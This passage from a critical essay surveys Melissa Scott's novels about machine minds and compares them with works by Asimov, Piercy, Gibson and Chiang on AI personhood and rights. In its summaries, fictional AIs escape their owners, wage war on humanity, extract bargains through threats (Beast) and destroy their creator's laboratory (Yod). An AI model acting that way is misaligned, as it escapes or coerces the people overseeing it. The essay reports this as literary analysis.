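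The complaints are mostly about the book's density. One Goodreads reader was halfway through before realising that Realpeace and Dreampeace were two groups. Another, writing in 2026, felt that jargon took the place of description. Kirkus Reviews thought the book solid but long-winded, with few new insights, and found it hard to see what the terrorists were so angry about. That last criticism is unfair, because Fortune explains their anger in the scene about the sarang.

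Publishers Weekly compared the novel with Isaac Asimov's early robot stories and judged that Scott understood better than he did how new technology affects working-class people. That is fair to the stories in *I, Robot* (1950), which mostly follow engineers and company staff working out why a robot is misbehaving and mention the unions' objections to robots only briefly. It is less fair to Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954), where robots take city workers' jobs and people riot. Scott's own view of the working class is also limited, because Li and Dhao are not among her three viewpoint characters. Fortune, a successful entertainer, explains the labourers' fears to the reader instead.

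## What Scott has said about machine minds, and how other writers have treated them

Scott gave her fullest account of AI and personhood in her 2019 interview with Thornton. He asked why science fiction works well for stories about AIs that want to have rights instead of being property. She answered that it is really the only kind of fiction that can handle the issue, because the writer can decide what the world is like and what has changed in it. But she didn't think there was "a whole lot of debate left" about AI rights as such, since quite a few stories had already covered them.

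Scott was more interested in what happens when a "genuine AI, an obvious person" appears in a world where some human beings, who are just as obviously people, lack the rights the AI would get. Three years earlier, the blog post *The hard problem of AI and other stories* (2016) had noted the same combination, saying that both Persephone novels are about when a program counts as a person and how its status compares with that of a racial underclass.

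Scott didn't name the earlier stories, but she said some were about apes altered to be intelligent. Robert Heinlein's "Jerry Was a Man" (1947) is one. A company plans to kill Jerry, an altered ape who is too old to work, and a court has to decide whether he has any rights. He helps to win his case by singing. In Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a robot spends much of his long life seeking recognition as a human being and gets it only after he has arranged for his own brain to fail. Both writers plainly want the reader to side with the ape and the robot, so it is understandable that Scott wanted a harder problem than whether Jerry should live.

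### How well her account fits the novels

Her description suits *Dreaming Metal* better than *Dreamships*. Celeste may well be a genuine AI, although reviewers hesitated to say so. Manfred is not obviously a person. Jian suspects that it is one, but Lyardin concludes that it isn't. In *Dreaming Metal*, Fortune calls it "just another construct, a clever mimic of true AI". The SF Encyclopedia describes *Dreamships* as a study of "a sentience slaved to travel the stars", which matches Jian's view of Manfred during the voyage but not the book's conclusion.

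The social tension in *Dreamships* doesn't depend on whether Manfred is a person. People rioted over a program that, if Lyardin was right, had no mind, so a convincing fake can set two groups against each other as well as a real AI can.

Scott described to Thornton a "vague consensus" that a being above some threshold of intelligence counts as a person. This leaves out much of the difficulty with Manfred. Jian and Lyardin could agree on the threshold and still disagree about whether Manfred meets it. The threshold might also give the wrong answer. Manfred is clever enough to escape its owner and find allies, but if it feels nothing, it is hard to see whom its rights would protect. Scott was answering one question in a long email interview, so it would be unfair to expect a complete theory from her.

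The consensus may exist among science fiction readers and writers, but there is little sign of it among the American public. In 2023, 38 per cent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69 per cent supported banning it, according to Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025). Since the researchers asked about sentient AI, doubts about present-day machines don't fully explain the low support for rights. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 went further, passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI, with no exception for a machine that turns out to have a mind. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, although whether a system can feel is a question of fact that a law can't settle.

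### Her other remarks

Scott has said little else about AI in general. In her Odyssey Writing Workshop interview, she advised writers to keep up with the field without joining every trend, and gave the singularity as an example of a trend she had skipped. The singularity is the idea that machines will improve so fast, perhaps by redesigning themselves, that people cannot foresee what comes after. She found the concept fascinating but said it "did nothing for me as a storyteller".

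Scott didn't explain why, but she told the blogger catherineldf (2018) that her novels tend to follow ordinary workers who decide for themselves to take part in larger events. A world changed beyond recognition would leave little room for such people. Persephone has programs that pass for persons, but it also has pilots looking for contracts and a stage manager preparing for the matinee.

Fantastic Fiction's description of Scott's guide for writers, *Conceiving the Heavens* (1997), lists characterisation, settings, invented languages and research among the book's topics, but not AI. Scott doesn't seem to have commented publicly on AI since 2022, so her view of today's chatbots is unknown.

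### Programs as wildlife

In *Night Sky Mine* (1996), computer programs have run wild after a disaster called the Crash. People interact with them through an interface that shows each program as a plant, an animal or a mythological creature, depending on its characteristics. The heroine, Ista Kelly, was the only survivor of a pirate raid on a mining platform. She is now a teenager learning to explore this wilderness and harvest useful programs from it.

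Scott told Thornton that the book was a way of imagining new metaphors for software and looking at their consequences. Wildlife is a third way to see a program, besides the tool and the oppressed person of the Persephone books. Nobody designed a wild program to please a customer, and it may compete with other programs or behave unexpectedly, but someone who hunts it need not think of it as a person. People still owe animals something, though, and a program might also be able to suffer without being able to hold a conversation, in which case a threshold of intelligence would miss it.

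### A prophet turned into a program

In *The Shapes of Their Hearts* (1998), people worship a machine mind. The founder of a religious group, the Seeking Children, left behind an artificial copy of himself called the Memoriant, which guides the priests who rule the planet Eden. Publishers Weekly names the founder as Gabril Aurik and calls the Memoriant a "wiseacre CyberGod". On her web page for the novel (2016), Scott calls the planet Idun, not Eden, and says the Memoriant formed when a tape of the prophet's mind was allowed to merge with an AI.

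The rest of human space keeps the planet under a blockade and forbids anything like an AI to leave it. Believers smuggle out copies of the Memoriant to spread the faith. According to Bourke's review in Reactor, after an explosion linked to them kills an important person on another planet, a criminal family sends one of its members, Anton Tso, to steal a copy. He isn't sure he should. Priests trap him in virtual space, and his bodyguard has to get him back with help from two officers whose job is to stop copies from leaving.

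Scott told Locus in January 1999 that the novel "took an abrupt right turn halfway through" and became a different and, she thought, better book. It moved towards philosophy and religion, and brought in biological robots as well as AI. She asked, "Where do you draw the line on a human being?" She also wanted to know how a traditional religion would adapt to such things, and what it would do to its believers, whether they had chosen it or been born into it.

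The line is hard to draw with the Memoriant because it began as a record of a human being. Manfred's admirers had to argue that a program could become a person, while the believers on Eden only have to argue that a person survived being copied. Their case may be harder than it looks, because a recording of somebody's mind might reproduce his opinions and temper without anybody being there to hold them. The Memoriant has also merged with an AI, so some of what it tells the priests may never have been Aurik's.

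The Children are also inconsistent about copies. Their faith condemns human cloning, which produced Tso, yet they revere a copied mind and make more copies of it. A clone shares his original's genes but has his own life and memories, so Tso is a separate person in a way that a fresh copy of the Memoriant may not be.

Scott's web page says that Tso must "stop the terrorism without killing God". That task would be clear enough with one Memoriant, but with many, destroying a copy might be a killing or might be closer to burning one Bible out of thousands. Jian faces a version of this problem in *Dreamships* when she copies Manfred, but the novel moves on before she has to decide what she owes the copy. Bourke enjoyed *The Shapes of Their Hearts* a lot, though she thought its religious side didn't entirely work.

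### The AI War

Scott's most recent novels about machine minds, *Finders* (2018) and *Fallen* (2023), are set after AIs have brought down a civilisation. The reviewer James Nicoll writes in *Reviews by Contributor* that a people called the Ancestors invented almost godlike AIs, which gave them everything they could want until the two sides went to war. Later societies live partly on the relics. Cassilde Sam, the heroine of *Finders*, salvages them for a living and is dying of an incurable disease when the story begins.

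According to StoryBundle's *Finders* page, Cassilde has visions in which the power that nearly destroyed the Ancestors whispers its own version of what happened. She has reason to distrust it because it wants to get free, but her own people's version is also unreliable, since they know the war only as a myth. Scott told Thornton that a further book, *Firstborn*, would go back to the Ancestors and tell the real story, in which treachery among them set off the war. The AIs may therefore have a better case than the legends suggest.

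In *Fallen*, rebel AIs are trapped in "the possible", another dimension that ships cross when they travel between stars. Publishers Weekly's *Fallen* (2023) says the AIs are still at war with humanity, though the reviewer found the background bewildering. In a scene on StoryBundle's *Fallen* page, the captain, Nic en Doroney, holds a forbidden Ancestral device and calls an AI named Beast to ask for safe passage. Beast turns down her first route as too busy and accepts another. She offers it 300 grams of material as payment, then 400, but it wants to "taste" her passenger and former lover, Rejane Novilis. Nic refuses because of the danger, but agrees when Rejane says she is willing.

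Nobody in the scene asks whether Beast is a person, but Nic has to care what it wants. She can't sell it or delete it, and it may betray her to the other AIs if she offends it. Celeste is gentler but in a much weaker position, since Fortune owns the equipment that Celeste runs on. The comparison is a little depressing, because Beast gets its way through threats while Celeste can only hope that Fortune stays kind.

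Nic also has evidence that Jian lacked, because the device lets her feel Beast's amusement and delight, while Jian could only watch what Manfred did. This evidence is not conclusive, since the device shows Nic what Beast sends, and a program that can imitate amusement in speech might also imitate it through the device. But Nic is trying to get through the possible alive, which only requires her to predict Beast's behaviour.

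### Four other stories

Celeste came about by accident, so Fortune never had to decide whether to make a mind. In Marge Piercy's *He, She and It* (1991), a scientist named Avram deliberately builds Yod, an artificial man, to defend a small town. Yod falls in love with a woman there and wants a family, but he is still a weapon and has to obey. He dies in an attack on the town's enemies, and arranges for Avram and the laboratory to be destroyed too, so that nobody can build another like him. "A weapon should not be conscious," he says in his last message. Piercy's answer is that nobody should make such beings, and most of the Americans surveyed by Anthis and Pauketat's team agreed, but that doesn't help Celeste, who already exists.

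Amy Thomson's *Virtual Girl* (1993) reveals far more of its machine's mind than *Dreaming Metal* does, because Scott never tells Celeste's side of the story. In Thomson's novel, a lonely programmer named Arnold builds a robot, Maggie, as a companion. At one point he tells her that she is the most important thing he has ever done, and that he needs her. She is overloaded and catches only that she is the most important thing, so she rearranges her priorities around herself. Thomson tells this from Maggie's side, along with her fear of the violent security program she carries, so readers don't have to wonder whether she is conscious, as they do with Celeste.

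William Gibson's *Idoru* (1996) is the closest to *Dreaming Metal* in its setting, because its AI is also a performer. Rei Toei is a Japanese pop star who exists only as software and projected images, and a human rock singer has announced that he wants to marry her. People argue about whether she is real, but everyone knows she is artificial, and her fame depends on it. Scott's Celeste can play in public only while the audience believes the performance is produced by clever effects. *Idoru* also has no equivalent of the human underclass that protests outside the theatre in *Dreaming Metal*, and Scott's novel is more convincing about why a thinking machine might want to hide that it can think.

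Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) explores what an owner should do next in more depth than Scott does. Its "digients" are digital creatures that learn slowly from the people who raise them. The company that makes them hires a former zookeeper, Ana, to help. A review in Strange Horizons observes that the digients' moral and legal status remains confused throughout, for owners and readers alike. Years later, when the owners badly need money, a company offers to pay for copies of the digients that it can train as sexual partners. One digient says he is willing, and his owner has to decide whether to respect that choice or to treat it as one a child could not make. Fortune has an easier decision when Celeste wants to join a band, because she can agree without wondering whether Celeste understands what it is asking for.

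In *A Political History of the Future* (2024), the critic Abigail Nussbaum describes a shift in more recent fiction towards AIs modelled on real technology, which can mimic a person without understanding what they say. The ones she discusses are terrifying because they are not people and humans have projected personhood onto them. Manfred partly resembles these AIs, but it understands enough to plan an escape, and Jian doesn't have to project much because Venya wrote the program to persuade people like her.
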